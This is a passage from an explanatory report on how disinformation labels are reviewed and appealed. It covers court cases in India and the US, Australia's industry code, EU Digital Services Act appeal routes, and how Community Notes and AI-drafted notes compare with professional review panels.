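The court found the rule vague and overbroad because it did not define "fake or false or misleading". It also found that the rule could have a chilling effect, leading people and platforms to suppress lawful speech to avoid trouble, and that it violated the constitutional rights to equality, to free expression and to practise a profession. The court rejected the idea that free speech includes a "right to the truth", according to The Tribune's *SC to hear Centre’s plea against HC verdict on ‘fake news’ rules*. The objection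 most relevant to review panels was that the rule made the government "a judge in its own cause", a phrase quoted in Hindustan Times' *SC to decide legality of Centre’s Fact-Check Unit, flags content damaging nation*.

The government appealed 400 days late. On 10 March 2026 the Supreme Court excused the delay and agreed to hear the case, but it refused to suspend the High Court's judgment, so the rule stayed void while the appeal went ahead. Chief Justice Surya Kant nonetheless called some platforms' conduct dangerous and said that clear guidelines were necessary.

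Tushar Mehta, who argued the government's case, said the rule was not meant to curb humour, satire or criticism. But that intention does little to protect critics when the rule leaves "misleading" undefined and the government, the party being criticised, decides what it means. The government does know some things a panel needs to know, such as whether a ministry issued a particular circular. It can publish that information, or give it to independent reviewers, without having any power over the platforms' legal protection.

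The Indian case also suggests that a government panel is not always less accountable than a private one. Kamra and the editors could rely on constitutional rights that mainly restrain the state. A user whose post Meta's fact-checkers have labelled generally has a weaker claim, because Meta is a private company. The judges also left a fuller record than most review panels do, with names, votes, reasons and a dissent.

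A platform or government can pay for a panel without controlling it. The funder could commit the money for several years, let another body appoint the members and give up the right to dismiss them over a verdict. These terms would make it harder for Meta to punish an unwelcome rating or for a government to fill the panel with loyal officials.

### Independent members in Australia

Australia has tried adding independent members to an industry scheme. DIGI, an association representing digital platforms, published a voluntary code on disinformation and misinformation in February 2021. It later created a complaints sub-committee, whose three original members were Anne Kruger, Victoria Rubensohn and Christopher Zinn, according to InnovationAus' *Big Tech misinformation efforts slammed as ‘woefully inadequate’*.

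The sub-committee hears complaints that a company has materially breached its commitments under the code. DIGI refuses complaints about individual posts or moderation decisions, so the local newspaper in the example could not use this process to challenge the Altered rating. It might have a case if the platform offered no way to report or contest anything.

The sub-committee's first decision concerned a failure of this kind. On 26 September 2023, weeks before a national referendum, the campaign group Reset Tech Australia noticed that X users could apparently no longer report political misinformation. According to its *Statement on removal of X's signatory status*, the group contacted X the next day, got no reply and complained to DIGI on 3 October. X refused to cooperate or fix the problem, and in November, after the vote, the sub-committee found a serious breach and withdrew X's status as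 a signatory.

Loss of signatory status was the harshest penalty available, but it did not restore the reporting tool. It also released X from publishing transparency reports under the code. ACMA (2024), a report by the Australian media regulator, called the penalty "a blunt instrument" for this reason. The independent members could rule against a major platform but had no way to make it comply.

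By September 2024 the sub-committee had considered only two complaints, both from Reset Tech Australia, one about X and one about Meta. Complaint numbers seemed low to ACMA given public concern about misinformation, and it asked for a clearer route from a platform's own complaint system to DIGI's. The narrow remit probably explains part of the shortage, because most people who want to complain have a particular post in mind.

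The code still operates, but its future is uncertain. ACMA's *Online disinformation and misinformation* lists eight signatories, including Google, Meta and TikTok, and still directs complaints about material breaches to DIGI. ACMA has no power to enforce the code, and a government plan to give it such powers failed at the end of 2024.

In 2025 DIGI began a review of the code and proposed removing misinformation from it. The code would then depend on proof of intent, which reviewers can rarely obtain. DIGI also considered making its administration committee, a separate body that oversees the code, purely advisory. The Centre for Media Transition at the University of Technology Sydney opposed both ideas, according to UTS (2025). It asked for the committee to keep its oversight role, with public members whom DIGI would pay and appoint through an open process.

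In November 2026 Australia passed a law that requires platforms to act against harmful content from 2027, with fines of up to 5% of global revenue (The Straits Times, *Australia passes law forcing internet platforms to take down harmful content*). The law replaces several online codes. Mondaq's *Digital Duty Of Care* (2026), an analysis of the draft bill, identifies these as the codes and standards for unlawful and harmful material, which a different regulator enforces. The disinformation code is probably not among them, so the new law may leave the sub-committee as weak as before.

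### Should a panel name its reviewers?

If a panel publishes its reviewers' names, outsiders can look for undeclared interests. Health Feedback named two reviewers, so its critics could investigate their affiliations, and the IFCN then confirmed that readers should have known about them. If Health Feedback had described the two only as "medical experts", the omission might never have been discovered.

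The same openness lets angry users find the reviewers. The Reuters Institute, drawing on the experience of fact-checkers in five Central and Eastern European countries, advised newsrooms to prepare for politicians who call them censors and to set clear protocols for online harassment. This advice doesn't show how common harassment is, but the danger is clear for a doctor who reviews claims about abortion, or for a local journalist who rates a powerful politician's video as fake. People who fear the consequences may vote cautiously or refuse to serve, and refusals would leave the panel to those who face the least risk.

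A panel can publish its members' qualifications and interests while keeping their identities confidential. For example, it could describe a member as "an obstetrician with 15 years' experience who holds an unpaid post in an abortion-rights group". Readers could then judge the member's competence and possible bias. They could not check the description themselves, so someone independent of the panel would have to know the members' identities and verify their declarations.

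If each reviewer kept a permanent pseudonym, such as "Reviewer 14", outsiders could look for a partisan pattern in that person's ratings over several years, which a list of qualifications wouldn't let them do. But a long voting history, combined with a detailed description, could reveal who the reviewer is.

Confidentiality is hardest to maintain in small fields. A country may have only one forensic audio specialist who speaks a certain language, so publishing that person's qualifications would identify them. The panel could publish a broader description and give the full details to its auditor, or it could pair a specialist from abroad with a local speaker.

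Someone should still answer publicly for each label. A named editor could sign the decision, explain it and correct it if it's wrong, while the reviewers remain anonymous. The editor may attract the abuse instead, but an organisation can protect one experienced employee more easily than a changing group of part-time reviewers. Reviewers who want public credit could choose to be named, provided the panel doesn't make this a condition of taking part.

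## How can a disinformation label be appealed?

On Facebook and Instagram, the poster usually appeals a label by asking the organisation that issued the rating to reconsider it. EU law may also let the poster complain to the platform and then to an independent body, though the platform doesn't have to follow that body's decision. In the United States, courts have dismissed two prominent lawsuits over fact-check labels.

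### What a fair appeal requires

In the earlier hypothetical, a newspaper's genuine recording of a mayor carries an Altered label on 3,000 copies. The newspaper needs notice of the label and every penalty that comes with it. Anyone can see the label, but an editor can't see a demotion and might attribute the drop in readers to a lack of interest in the story.

The newspaper also needs reasons it can answer. It can do little except deny a bare claim that the recording is altered, but if the fact-checker explains that a detector found synthetic speech in the second minute, the newspaper can produce the original file. It needs access to the evidence too, because the reviewers may have judged a doctored copy, which the newspaper can discover only by hearing that copy. Fact-checkers may have to withhold a confidential source's name, but they can still describe what the source told them.

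Deadlines should give the poster time to gather evidence and require the reviewers to answer quickly. Someone who took no part in the first decision should hear the appeal, since a reviewer who misread the evidence once may misread it again.

If the appeal succeeds, the platform should remove the label from all 3,000 copies, lift the demotions and cancel any penalty points against the accounts that posted them. People who shared a copy shouldn't each have to file an appeal. Lost distribution is harder to repair because the story is no longer news. The platform could show the post again to followers who missed it and tell people who saw the label that it was wrong. Meta already notifies people when fact-checkers rate something they have shared, so it could use the same system to announce a reversal.

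### Correcting a post and disputing a rating

A poster who asks for a *correction* accepts the rating and changes the post, while one who files a *dispute* argues that the rating was wrong from the start. Myth Detector, a fact-checking site in Georgia, directs people who agree with its rating to the correction route.

Instagram sets different requirements for corrections and disputes. To correct an image or video post, the poster rewrites the caption and states clearly that it contains a correction. To dispute a rating, the poster explains why it was inaccurate and links to a source. In either case, deleting the post leaves the strike on the account and prevents the fact-checker from processing a request, according to Full Fact's *How we suggest people on Facebook and Instagram correct posts*. People who only shared someone else's false post are in the same position as its creator.

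Meta removes the label, stops reducing the post's distribution and cancels the strike after either a successful correction or a successful dispute. This encourages people to fix their mistakes, but it also puts pressure on posters who were right. A publisher losing advertising income might "correct" an accurate post because the fact-checker is likely to accept a correction sooner than a dispute. Any count of changed ratings should separate corrections from successful disputes, because a correction is not evidence that the fact-checker made an error.

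### An appeal against a Meta rating

To appeal a rating under Instagram's instructions, the poster opens the fact-check notification, taps "Request review" and chooses a reason. The poster can ask only once for each rating and should do so within seven days of the notification. Fact-checkers try to answer within three business days, though they may ignore requests that contain threats or harassment. If nobody has processed the request after 14 days, Meta rejects it automatically, so a request can fail without anyone having read it.

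An appeal is harder to win when several organisations have rated the same post. Each of them receives the request, and although one rating is enough to impose a penalty, Meta lifts the penalties only if all of them change their ratings. If three organisations have made the same mistake and each independently has an 80% chance of recognising it, all three will do so only about half the time.

The fact-checker that issued the rating normally decides the appeal. Reason reported that one of its writers contacted Facebook and Science Feedback about a "false information" label on an article. Science Feedback reviewed the rating, admitted it was a mistake, removed it and apologised. A Facebook communications manager told the writer that fact-checkers were responsible for processing appeals. Few posters can get such a reply from a company's press staff.

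Meta's own role in appeals is less clear. Meta says it does not change ratings, yet Instagram tells users that "a fact-checker or Meta" may decide to change one. Meta might mean that it corrects matching errors, where its software has attached an accurate rating to the wrong post. Instagram doesn't promise users a new reviewer, access to the evidence, or that a successful appeal will also correct the labels on matched copies.

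The Oversight Board probably can't review a rating, since it reviews Meta's decisions and Meta treats the rating as someone else's. Instagram's instructions for contesting a fact-check don't include an appeal to the Board. Users can take a decision to the Board only after asking Meta to review it, and Instagram warns that not all decisions are eligible. The Board could still consider whether Meta was right to remove a fact-checked post or leave it up. It can also advise Meta on the programme as a whole, as it did in its 2026 opinion on crowd notes.

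### What EU law adds

Three articles of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) create a longer route for users in the EU.

Article 17 requires a platform to give a *statement of reasons* when it restricts a post or account. The statement must cover the facts the platform relied on, any use of automated tools and the rule the post broke. It must also tell the user how to challenge the decision, according to *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, a copy of the law from the compliance firm Prighter. The newspaper therefore gets notice and reasons, but not a right to see the evidence.

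Article 20 of the Digital Services Act requires platforms, except small ones, to run an internal complaint system. Users can complain free of charge for at least six months after the decision (Hannes Snellman, *Art. 20 DSA*). Qualified staff must supervise the outcome, and the platform may not decide a complaint solely by automated means. This doesn't guarantee a careful review, because a hurried employee who approves the software's answer might satisfy the wording.

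Article 21 lets users take the dispute to any out-of-court body that a national regulator has certified. The body must be independent of the platform and have expertise in the subject. Both sides must engage in good faith, but the body cannot impose a binding settlement. Users can also go to court at any stage.

These articles apply to restrictions that a platform imposes because content is illegal or breaches its terms and conditions, so whether they cover a particular label depends on what the platform does and why.

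| What happens | Do the three articles apply? |
| --- | --- |
| The platform removes a post under its misinformation rules | Yes |
| The platform lowers a post in the feed after a False, Altered or Partly False rating | Yes, if the reason is a breach of its terms |
| A warning screen hides the post until the user clicks | Probably, on the same condition |
| The platform stops recommending a post rated Missing Context | Probably, on the same condition |
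| The account loses its advertising income | Yes, on the same condition |
| A notice appears beside a post that keeps its normal reach | Probably not |
| A fact-checker criticises the post on its own website | No |

The condition matters because Meta could argue that a post rated False doesn't breach its terms, so demoting it requires no statement of reasons. Meta describes its fact-checking penalties as separate from strikes for violating its Community Standards. But the Act defines terms and conditions as all clauses governing the relationship between platform and user, whatever the platform calls them, and a published rule that posts rated False will lose reach looks like such a clause. This reading is stronger because otherwise a platform could escape the law by moving a penalty to a different web page.

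If that reading is right, Instagram's seven-day window is far shorter than the six months that Article 20 requires, and automatic rejection after 14 days is hard to reconcile with the rule on human supervision. Meta could comply by giving EU users a separate way to complain, alongside the fact-checker's review.

The EU's AI Act adds little, because its human oversight duty probably doesn't apply to ordinary disinformation classifiers. Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them, override their output and stay alert to automation bias, which are the conditions a review panel needs. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes recruitment, credit scoring and policing, but not scoring posts for falsehood. The closest entry covers systems intended to influence elections or people's votes. A classifier may affect what voters read, but a platform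 that uses it to find false claims could fairly say that it isn't intended to influence votes.

### What out-of-court bodies have decided

Appeals Centre Europe, a certified body, handles disputes about Facebook, Instagram, Threads, TikTok, YouTube and Pinterest. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) records 10,285 decisions between April 2025 and March 2026. In 7,378 of them, or 72%, the platform had not supplied the content, so the centre found for the user by default without judging the case. Most of these defaults concerned suspended accounts.

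The centre examined the content in the remaining 2,907 cases.

| Cases decided after examining the content | Platform overturned | Platform upheld | Share overturned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All subjects | 1,714 | 1,193 | 59% |
| Misinformation that the platform left up | 96 | 214 | 31% |
| Misinformation that the platform removed | 0 | 12 | 0% |

The centre overturned the platform in only 30% of the misinformation cases it examined, though counting defaults as victories would put users' success rate at 88%. Nearly all of these misinformation cases came from people who wanted a post taken down, not from people defending their own. The 30% rate doesn't establish that the platforms judged the truth well, because the centre assesses whether a platform followed its own policies, and those policies allow many false posts to stay up. Meta, for instance, removes misinformation only in limited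 cases.

None of these figures concerns a fact-check label. The centre began accepting disputes about warning screens and demoted posts only in March 2026. Its test could be a problem for posters in these disputes, because Meta's policy is to demote whatever a fact-checker rates False, and a demotion could follow that policy even when the rating is wrong. The appeal will be useful only if the centre also examines the rating.

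Speed and compliance are further weaknesses. The centre's decisions took 65 days on average, which is too long for a post about this week's news. In one case, a media development group complained about a TikTok video that used AI to make a newsreader appear to say false things about Russian missile strikes. The centre decided that the video broke TikTok's rules, but it was still online in mid-April 2026. The centre also examined the posts and reached decisions in more than 1,000 cases that three civil society groups brought about hate speech and similar content. It knew of only a handful of cases in which platforms had carried out those decisions.

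The service does have advantages over asking a fact-checker to review its own work. It is free for users, and its reviewers' pay doesn't depend on what they decide, according to Appeals Centre Europe's *Frequently asked questions*.

Far more people use the platforms' internal appeal systems. According to European Commission figures reported in *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026), users had contested 165 million moderation decisions internally, and platforms had reversed about 30% of them. Those figures cover every kind of moderation, so they don't show how often appeals against misinformation labels succeed.

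### Two American lawsuits

A court can order a remedy that an out-of-court body can only recommend. In the United States, though, speakers who sue over a label have struggled to get past the first stage of the case.

John Stossel, a journalist with over a million Facebook followers, posted a video in September 2020 about that year's forest fires in California. In a review, Science Feedback's climate site had called it misleading to claim that poor management, not climate change, causes forest fires. Facebook put a Missing Context label on the video and linked to the review. Stossel objected that he had acknowledged a role for climate change. In 2021, Facebook labeled another of his videos Partly False, and he alleged that his monthly advertising revenue then fell by nearly half. He sued Meta and Science Feedback for defamation.

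In *Stossel v. Meta Platforms, Inc. et al* (2022), the US District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed Stossel's complaint without letting him amend it. The court treated the labels on his videos as subjective judgments, and therefore as opinion protected by the US Constitution. The linked articles disclosed the facts behind those judgments, and Stossel had not identified a false fact in either article. Facebook's use of the term "fact-check" did not change the court's conclusion.

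Stossel argued that viewers would take the labels as statements of fact, and he had a point, since few people who see "Partly False" on a video will think they are reading an opinion. But his lawyers did not identify any factual errors in the articles, which they could have challenged. The court also used a California law against suits that discourage public debate to strike out the claim. That law can make the loser pay the other side's legal fees, and Goldman (2022), in *Facebook Defeats Lawsuit Over Its Fact-Checking Explanations*, expected Stossel to owe tens of thousands of dollars.

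In spring 2020 the commentator Candace Owens posted that officials were overstating COVID-19 deaths, and she later gave figures suggesting that flu deaths had collapsed. Lead Stories labelled the earlier post "Hoax Alert" and "False", and USA Today found errors in the flu figures. Facebook then stopped her from running advertisements. She sued Lead Stories for defamation, and both Lead Stories and USA Today for interfering with her business.

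A Delaware trial court dismissed the case in July 2021, and the Delaware Supreme Court (2022) upheld the decision for the same reasons. Unlike the California court, the trial judge compared the fact-check with Owens's evidence. She had cited a British pathologist's article as proof that American deaths were overstated, but the article concerned British methods and noted that countries counted deaths differently. The judge read "Hoax Alert" as exaggeration that warned readers to be careful, not as an accusation that Owens had lied.

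The judge accepted that Owens had a contract with Facebook and that an outsider could wrongfully interfere with it. But publishing constitutionally protected speech could not count as wrongful interference, so she still had to show that the articles were false. As a public figure, she also had to show that the publishers knew they were false or recklessly disregarded the truth.

These rulings leave little room for a challenge, but a speaker might succeed by identifying a specific false fact in the fact-check. Someone who isn't a public figure would usually have less to prove about the publisher's state of mind. A speaker who just thinks the rating is too harsh has almost no chance. The California decision also gives fact-checkers a reason to publish their evidence, which a poster needs for an ordinary appeal. Neither court decided whether Meta would be responsible for a label that an outside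 fact-checker chose.

In June 2025, the US Supreme Court declined, without giving reasons, to hear a case that Children's Health Defense had brought against Meta, Science Feedback and PolitiFact's owner, as Sherman (2025) reported for PolitiFact.

### What a reversal rate measures

Platforms and appeal bodies often publish the share of appeals that succeed, which readers can easily mistake for the share of all decisions that were wrong. Suppose a panel issues 10,000 labels and gets 500 wrong. Posters appeal 200 labels, and the appeal panel correctly reverses 100. The appeal success rate is then 50%, while the share of labels that were wrong is 5%.

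- Error rate: 500 ÷ 10,000 = 5%
- Reversal rate: 100 ÷ 200 = 50%
- Wrong labels that remain: 500 − 100 = 400

The panel got 95% of its labels right, so the 50% does not show that it is no better than a coin toss. It also does not show that the panel has corrected its mistakes, since four out of five are still in place. The Appeals Centre's 59% and the Commission's 30% call for the same caution, because people choose which decisions to contest.

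The reversal rate can fall even as more wrong labels are corrected. If the platform made appeals easier, posters might contest 1,000 labels and win 200 of those appeals. The reversal rate would drop from 50% to 20%, but only 300 wrong labels would remain.

Finding the other mistakes requires checking labels that nobody appealed. If the appeal panel caught every wrong label it saw, the remaining 400 wrong labels are all among the 9,800 unappealed ones. Posters may not have appealed because they missed the notification, thought the penalty too small to fight, or assumed they would lose. A random sample of 500 unappealed labels would contain about 20 wrong ones.

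### Who should sit on an appeal panel?

An appeal panel that is no more accurate than the first panel can do harm. Suppose its decisions are right 80% of the time. If it hears the 200 appeals above, half of them against wrong labels, it will correct 80 mistakes and wrongly lift 20 correct labels. If all 10,000 posters appeal, it will correct 400 mistakes but wrongly lift 1,900 correct labels. An appeal panel therefore needs to be more accurate than the first panel, or to reverse a label only when the poster points to a specific error or new evidence.

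An appeals process can assign more reviewers to each case because it handles fewer cases. If 200 of 10,000 labels were appealed, five reviewers per appeal would make 1,000 judgments, a tenth as many as if one person reviewed every label.

Extra members will help little if they think like the first panel. For example, if an independent appeal panel would recognise 80% of wrong labels, a panel that shares the first panel's sources and assumptions, and so repeats its mistake half the time, would recognise only 40%. Colleagues from the same newsroom are better than the original reviewers, but people from another organisation are better still. Appeal reviewers should also form a view of the evidence before they read the first panel's reasoning, which could sway them much as a classifier's score would.

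The best membership for an appeal panel depends on what the poster disputes. If the newspaper says its recording is genuine, the panel needs a forensic specialist and someone who speaks the mayor's language, especially if the first panel had neither. If everyone agrees on the facts but the poster objects to the word "misleading", a politically mixed group that includes laypeople would be more useful than technical experts, because the answer depends partly on which omissions people consider important. If the software attached a correct verdict to the wrong post, one trained employee can compare the two and fix the mistake the same day.

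Laypeople may be more useful on appeals than in the first review. Crowdworkers in Resnick and colleagues' study did best when they searched for evidence, and an appeal often leaves more time for that than the first review of a fast-moving hoax. A large, well-qualified jury might also be more acceptable to people who distrust fact-checkers, which matters because a fact-checker has just ruled against every appellant. The appeal panel should follow the same conflict-of-interest rules as the first panel. No experiment has compared appeal panels with different members, so an organisation that sets one up should include among the appeals some labels it knows to be wrong and some it knows to be right, and count how often the panel reverses each kind.

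## How do crowd notes and AI fact-checkers compare with a panel?

Facebook users can ask for a review of a fact-checker's rating, but they had no way to appeal a Community Note when the Oversight Board examined the system in March 2026, though Meta was considering letting people request more ratings. Crowd notes and AI fact-checkers also differ from panels in who controls the label, whose judgment counts and who is responsible for mistakes.

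| | Review panel | Community Notes | Notes drafted by AI | AI fact-checker alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who controls the label? | Reviewers, within the platform's rules | An algorithm that uses contributors' ratings | The same algorithm, but AI writes the text | Whoever runs the system |
| Whose judgment counts? | A few selected people | Volunteers who usually disagree | Volunteers, who accept or reject the AI's draft | The model, and the sources it finds |
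| Who answers for errors? | An identifiable organisation | No identifiable person, since contributors are anonymous | Often nobody identifiable | The operator, if users know who that is |
| How can someone challenge a label? | Appeal to the same reviewers or another body | Hope that further ratings remove it | Rate the draft or suggest a change | No standard route |

### From a draft to a published note

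A contributor to Meta's system writes a note on a public post and links to a source. Other contributors rate the note helpful or not helpful and choose a reason, such as how neutral its language is. If contributors who have usually disagreed find the note helpful, and it doesn't break Meta's content rules, Meta shows it under the post. The post keeps its reach and advertising income, according to the Oversight Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*. Contributors must be adults with accounts more than six months old, and Meta admits them gradually and at random from a waiting list.

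Meta built its system on the open-source algorithm from X. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, set out the basic model, which predicts how a rater *u* will rate a note *n*:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

A rating of "helpful" counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. The constant μ is the general level of ratings, and i_u is how generous or harsh the rater tends to be. The note's own score, i_n, measures how helpful people find it whatever their viewpoint. The factors f_u and f_n place the rater and the note on a line with zero in the middle. If both are on the same side, the product of the two factors is positive and raises the predicted rating. The software calculates these positions entirely from past ratings and uses no data about anyone's politics.

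The algorithm decides whether to publish a note based on i_n, so support from a shared viewpoint doesn't help. In a hypothetical example, μ is 0.3, i_u is zero for everyone, one camp has a viewpoint score of +1 and the other −1, and a note needs an i_n of at least 0.4. Each note gets 100 ratings, 90 of them from the +1 camp.

| | Helpful ratings from the +1 camp | Helpful ratings from the −1 camp | Overall support | i_n | f_n | Result |
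| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Note A | 90 of 90 | 0 of 10 | 90% | 0.2 | 0.5 | Hidden |
| Note B | 72 of 90 | 8 of 10 | 80% | 0.5 | 0 | Shown |

For note A, the model must satisfy 0.3 + i_n + f_n = 1 and 0.3 + i_n − f_n = 0, so i_n = 0.2. Note B has less support overall but passes because both camps like it equally.

A note can also fail when nobody objects to it. If only the +1 camp rates note A, any i_n and f_n that add up to 0.7 fit the ratings. The model penalises large values, and X's code penalises i_n five times as heavily as f_n. The model therefore attributes most of the support to viewpoint, leaving an i_n of about 0.12. X's full system adds other models and filters, but the result is similar. A note with dozens of mostly positive ratings can stay hidden because the ratings came from one side, according to *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a study by the R Street Institute,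 an American think tank.

A panel can label a claim false on strong evidence even if half the public objects. Under Community Notes, either camp can block an accurate note by rejecting or ignoring it, but neither can easily impose a label on the other.

### Whose disagreement does the algorithm measure?

The model allows for only one line of disagreement. Andreou and Sirivianos refitted it to 212.9 million ratings of X notes and found at least two. One was left-right politics, and they interpreted the other as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets. Among notes that had at least 100 ratings and barely divided people politically, X had published 71.5% of those that also caused little disagreement on the second line, but only 11.7% of those that caused the most.

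Some of the hidden notes may have been less helpful. But a note that persuades left-wing and right-wing readers who trust health agencies may still stay hidden because people who distrust the agencies reject it. Notes on vaccine claims seem especially likely to have this problem, and vaccine misinformation is among the most harmful kinds.

Community Notes has too few raters in small languages. X published 7.76% of Greek-script notes, compared with 10.85% of all notes. When Andreou and Sirivianos held the number of ratings per note constant, the Greek figure rose to 11.68%, so the publication rule itself didn't seem to disadvantage Greek notes. A panel needs only a few competent Greek speakers, whereas Community Notes needs enough Greek-speaking raters on both sides of each dispute.

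X's crowd notes also rely heavily on relatively few users. In 2024, the most active 1% of authors wrote almost a third of the notes that X's raters found helpful, according to Indicator, a publication about online deception. A small minority of users cast most of the ratings.

X's system has one clear advantage in accountability, because the company publishes its code, notes and anonymised ratings. Andreou and Sirivianos could rerun the basic model in about three hours on one rented graphics processor, whereas nobody can rerun a panel's discussion. In an earlier check, their scores separated published notes from rejected ones almost perfectly. Meta has said that it will publish similar data, but in March 2026 the Board had only summary figures, which it had to keep confidential. Even full data would show how a wrong note passed but would not identify anyone who has to correct it.

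### Coverage, delay and manipulation

Most proposed notes never appear. The Board cites a study of X from January 2021 to January 2025, in which raters approved 8.3% of notes for publication and 87.7% were still waiting for more ratings. Many of the unpublished notes were presumably poor or unnecessary, but in another study the Board cites, X never showed an accurate note on 74% of the misleading posts for which someone had written one.

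By September 2026, Meta's American contributors had produced more than 50,000 notes. *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like* (Mündges, 2026) compares this with the 49.34 million fact-check labels that Meta applied in the EU in 2025 alone. The EU is a larger market, but the main reason for the gap is probably that notes lack claim matching, so every copy of a post needs its own note and ratings. The comparison therefore shows how much more often users would have seen a label, but not that fact-checkers examined more claims.

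The gap could be even larger, because Mündges assumes that the 50,000 notes were all published. Meta's figure of 15,000 a year earlier included every note contributors had written, and only about 6% of those, or 900, had been published, according to the Buenos Aires Times.

Notes also cover different claims. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, looked at posts that the American bureau of the news agency AFP had fact-checked since April 2025. Only 3.0% of those on Instagram had a note, compared with 20.5% on X. Meta replied that it now puts notes on twice as many American posts a day as it labelled under its old fact-checking programme, and that its system is newer than X's. Mantzarlis's figures and Meta's could both be right, since contributors may annotate many posts that AFP would never check. They can also write about politicians' speech and opinions,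 which Meta doesn't let its fact-checkers rate. But the posts without notes included false claims about children's vaccines and voter fraud, which a good system shouldn't miss.

Estimates of how long crowd notes take depend on what researchers measure. The Board cites one study of X that found an average delay of 26 hours and another in which notes appeared an average of 65.7 hours after the post. The R Street Institute found a median of about six hours, but it measured only the time from the writing of a note to its first verdict, and only for notes that got one. Panels aren't necessarily quicker, since *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which notes appeared sooner than professional fact-checks. A panel's advantage comes after it has checked a post, because software can then label each new copy at once.

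Emergencies leave little time for raters to agree. Five prominent accounts that had spread false information published 1,060 posts on X at the height of the riots that followed the 2024 Southport stabbings in England. Only one of those posts received a note, according to research the Board cites, though not all of them were necessarily false.

Groups can also join a crowd to manipulate it. The Board cites research on X in which bad-faith raters could suppress selected helpful notes when they made up 5% to 20% of all raters. Andreou and Sirivianos describe similar findings from a simulation, which show that the weakness exists but not how often anyone exploits it. Meta told the Board it had found no coordinated gaming, but its notes stay open to new ratings for two weeks after they appear, so a group could still vote one down. Blocking a note is probably easier than getting a false one published,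 because blocking only requires one camp to withhold its support.

Crowd notes partly depend on the professional fact-checkers they are supposed to replace. One study the Board cites found that fact-checking organisations were the third most common source in notes worldwide. Andreou and Sirivianos cite another that found only limited reliance on fact-checkers, so the degree of dependence is uncertain. Contributors in a country with few independent news outlets would have the most trouble finding sources to replace fact-checkers.

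### The Oversight Board's advice on expansion

Meta asked the Board which factors should lead it to leave a country out when it expanded Community Notes beyond the United States. The Board's opinion of 26 March 2026 gave criteria but no list of countries. It advised Meta to leave out:

- countries with repressive governments and weak civil societies, until Meta can show that it protects contributors' identities;
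- countries with a history of large, coordinated disinformation networks, until tests show that Meta's safeguards work;
- countries in crisis or protracted conflict;
- countries where many people have persistent difficulty getting online.

The Board also wanted Meta to delay notes where it couldn't support the local languages, and to avoid introducing them around major elections if its safeguards were inadequate. It urged extreme caution in countries where several divisions, such as religion, caste and language, drive political violence. In such a country, two rival majorities might share a prejudice against a minority and both approve a hostile note about it, and the algorithm would count their agreement as a sign of quality.

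The Board approved of notes as a way to add information without restricting speech. But it had serious doubts about using them as the main or only remedy for misinformation that Meta doesn't remove, because notes are slow to appear, few in number and dependent on other reliable sources.

The opinion did not evaluate how well notes had worked in the United States, compare them with fact-checking or recommend whether Meta should keep its fact-checkers. It neither endorsed nor opposed expansion. The Board went further in a statement that September, urging Meta not to treat notes as a direct replacement for fact-checking.

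Meta said in its reply, *Community Notes PAO*, updated on 5 June 2026, that it was "implementing in part" the Board's only formal recommendation. The Board had asked Meta for its criteria every six months, with evidence of how it applied them to each country. Meta promised to report on its progress and any criteria it considered, but did not commit to that timetable or to a country-by-country account.

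Three months later, Meta began its test in 16 Latin American countries. The International Fact-Checking Network objected that some of these countries met the Board's grounds for exclusion, according to Engadget's *Meta is testing Community Notes in Latin America. Fact checkers are worried* (2026). The network cited Nicaragua's arbitrary detention of dissidents, documented disinformation networks in El Salvador and Ecuador, and instability in Venezuela. Meta did not directly answer the criticism.

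In Meta's defense, the Board wanted tests before any launch, and hidden notes can't mislead the public. But Nicaraguans who sign up as contributors could be at risk before any note appears if the government can find out who took part. Mündges adds that Meta hasn't said what publication rate, speed or coverage would count as success. Without that standard, outsiders can't tell whether a country has failed the test.

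### When AI writes and people rate

X has let developers submit AI-written notes since 2025. As with notes written by people, contributors rate them and an algorithm decides whether to show them. The R Street Institute studied 31,464 notes that 24 AI accounts wrote between September 2025 and March 2026. X showed 18.0% of them, compared with 8.9% of notes written by people. When raters reached a verdict, they found 88.8% of the AI notes helpful, compared with 68.5% of the human ones.

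This is good evidence that AI can write notes that people with different views accept. It doesn't show that AI is better at judging the same claims, because the AI accounts and the human authors wrote about different posts. The AI notes also cited more sources, including Reuters, Snopes and PolitiFact, so some of their success depends on the work of professional journalists. Raters judge whether a note is helpful, which isn't quite the same as whether it is true.

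AI has concentrated note writing among a few contributors. In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of the notes visible on X, Indicator reported. Human raters still approved each note, but the operators of those eight accounts had a large influence over which claims received one. The Board worried that similar AI systems would produce similar reasoning and crowd out minority views. Meta told the Board that a person must submit every note on Meta's platforms, though contributors may use AI to help them write.

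In February 2026 X introduced *collaborative notes*. An experienced contributor flags a post, and X's chatbot, Grok, drafts a note. Other contributors rate the draft and can suggest changes. The system then decides which suggestions to adopt and whether to issue a new version. De and colleagues analysed all 19,146 versions of these notes that X had produced for 10,600 posts by 5 May 2026, along with 211,850 ratings and suggestions.

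The system adopted 37.7% of suggestions that criticised a source and 31.3% of those about wording or format, but only 1.2% of value judgments. On average, the last version of a note scored higher than the first. Suggestions that challenged a claim were associated with an increase of 0.085 in the note's own score (i_n in the earlier example).

Human feedback probably caused some of this improvement, but the study can't establish how much. X is more likely to replace badly rated drafts, and the draft that follows an unusually low-scoring one will tend to score higher even if the feedback is useless. The raters also changed, since only 40.9% of those who rated a first version also rated the second.

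X publicly showed only 1.8% of collaborative notes, compared with 14.1% of other AI notes and 9.0% of human notes from the same period. Even if the 1.8% counts every version of a note separately, at most about 3% of the posts got a visible collaborative note. A shortage of ratings seems to be a major cause, as the median collaborative note had five raters while the median human note had 23. The posts may also have been harder, since 76.5% of them had attracted no other note.

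People still controlled which posts entered the process and whether a note appeared, but not how the note was worded. A contributor who spotted an error could vote against the draft, suggest a correction or write a separate note, but Grok's next version could still contain the error. A panel member can change the text, or at least record a dissent.

### The case for AI-first fact-checking

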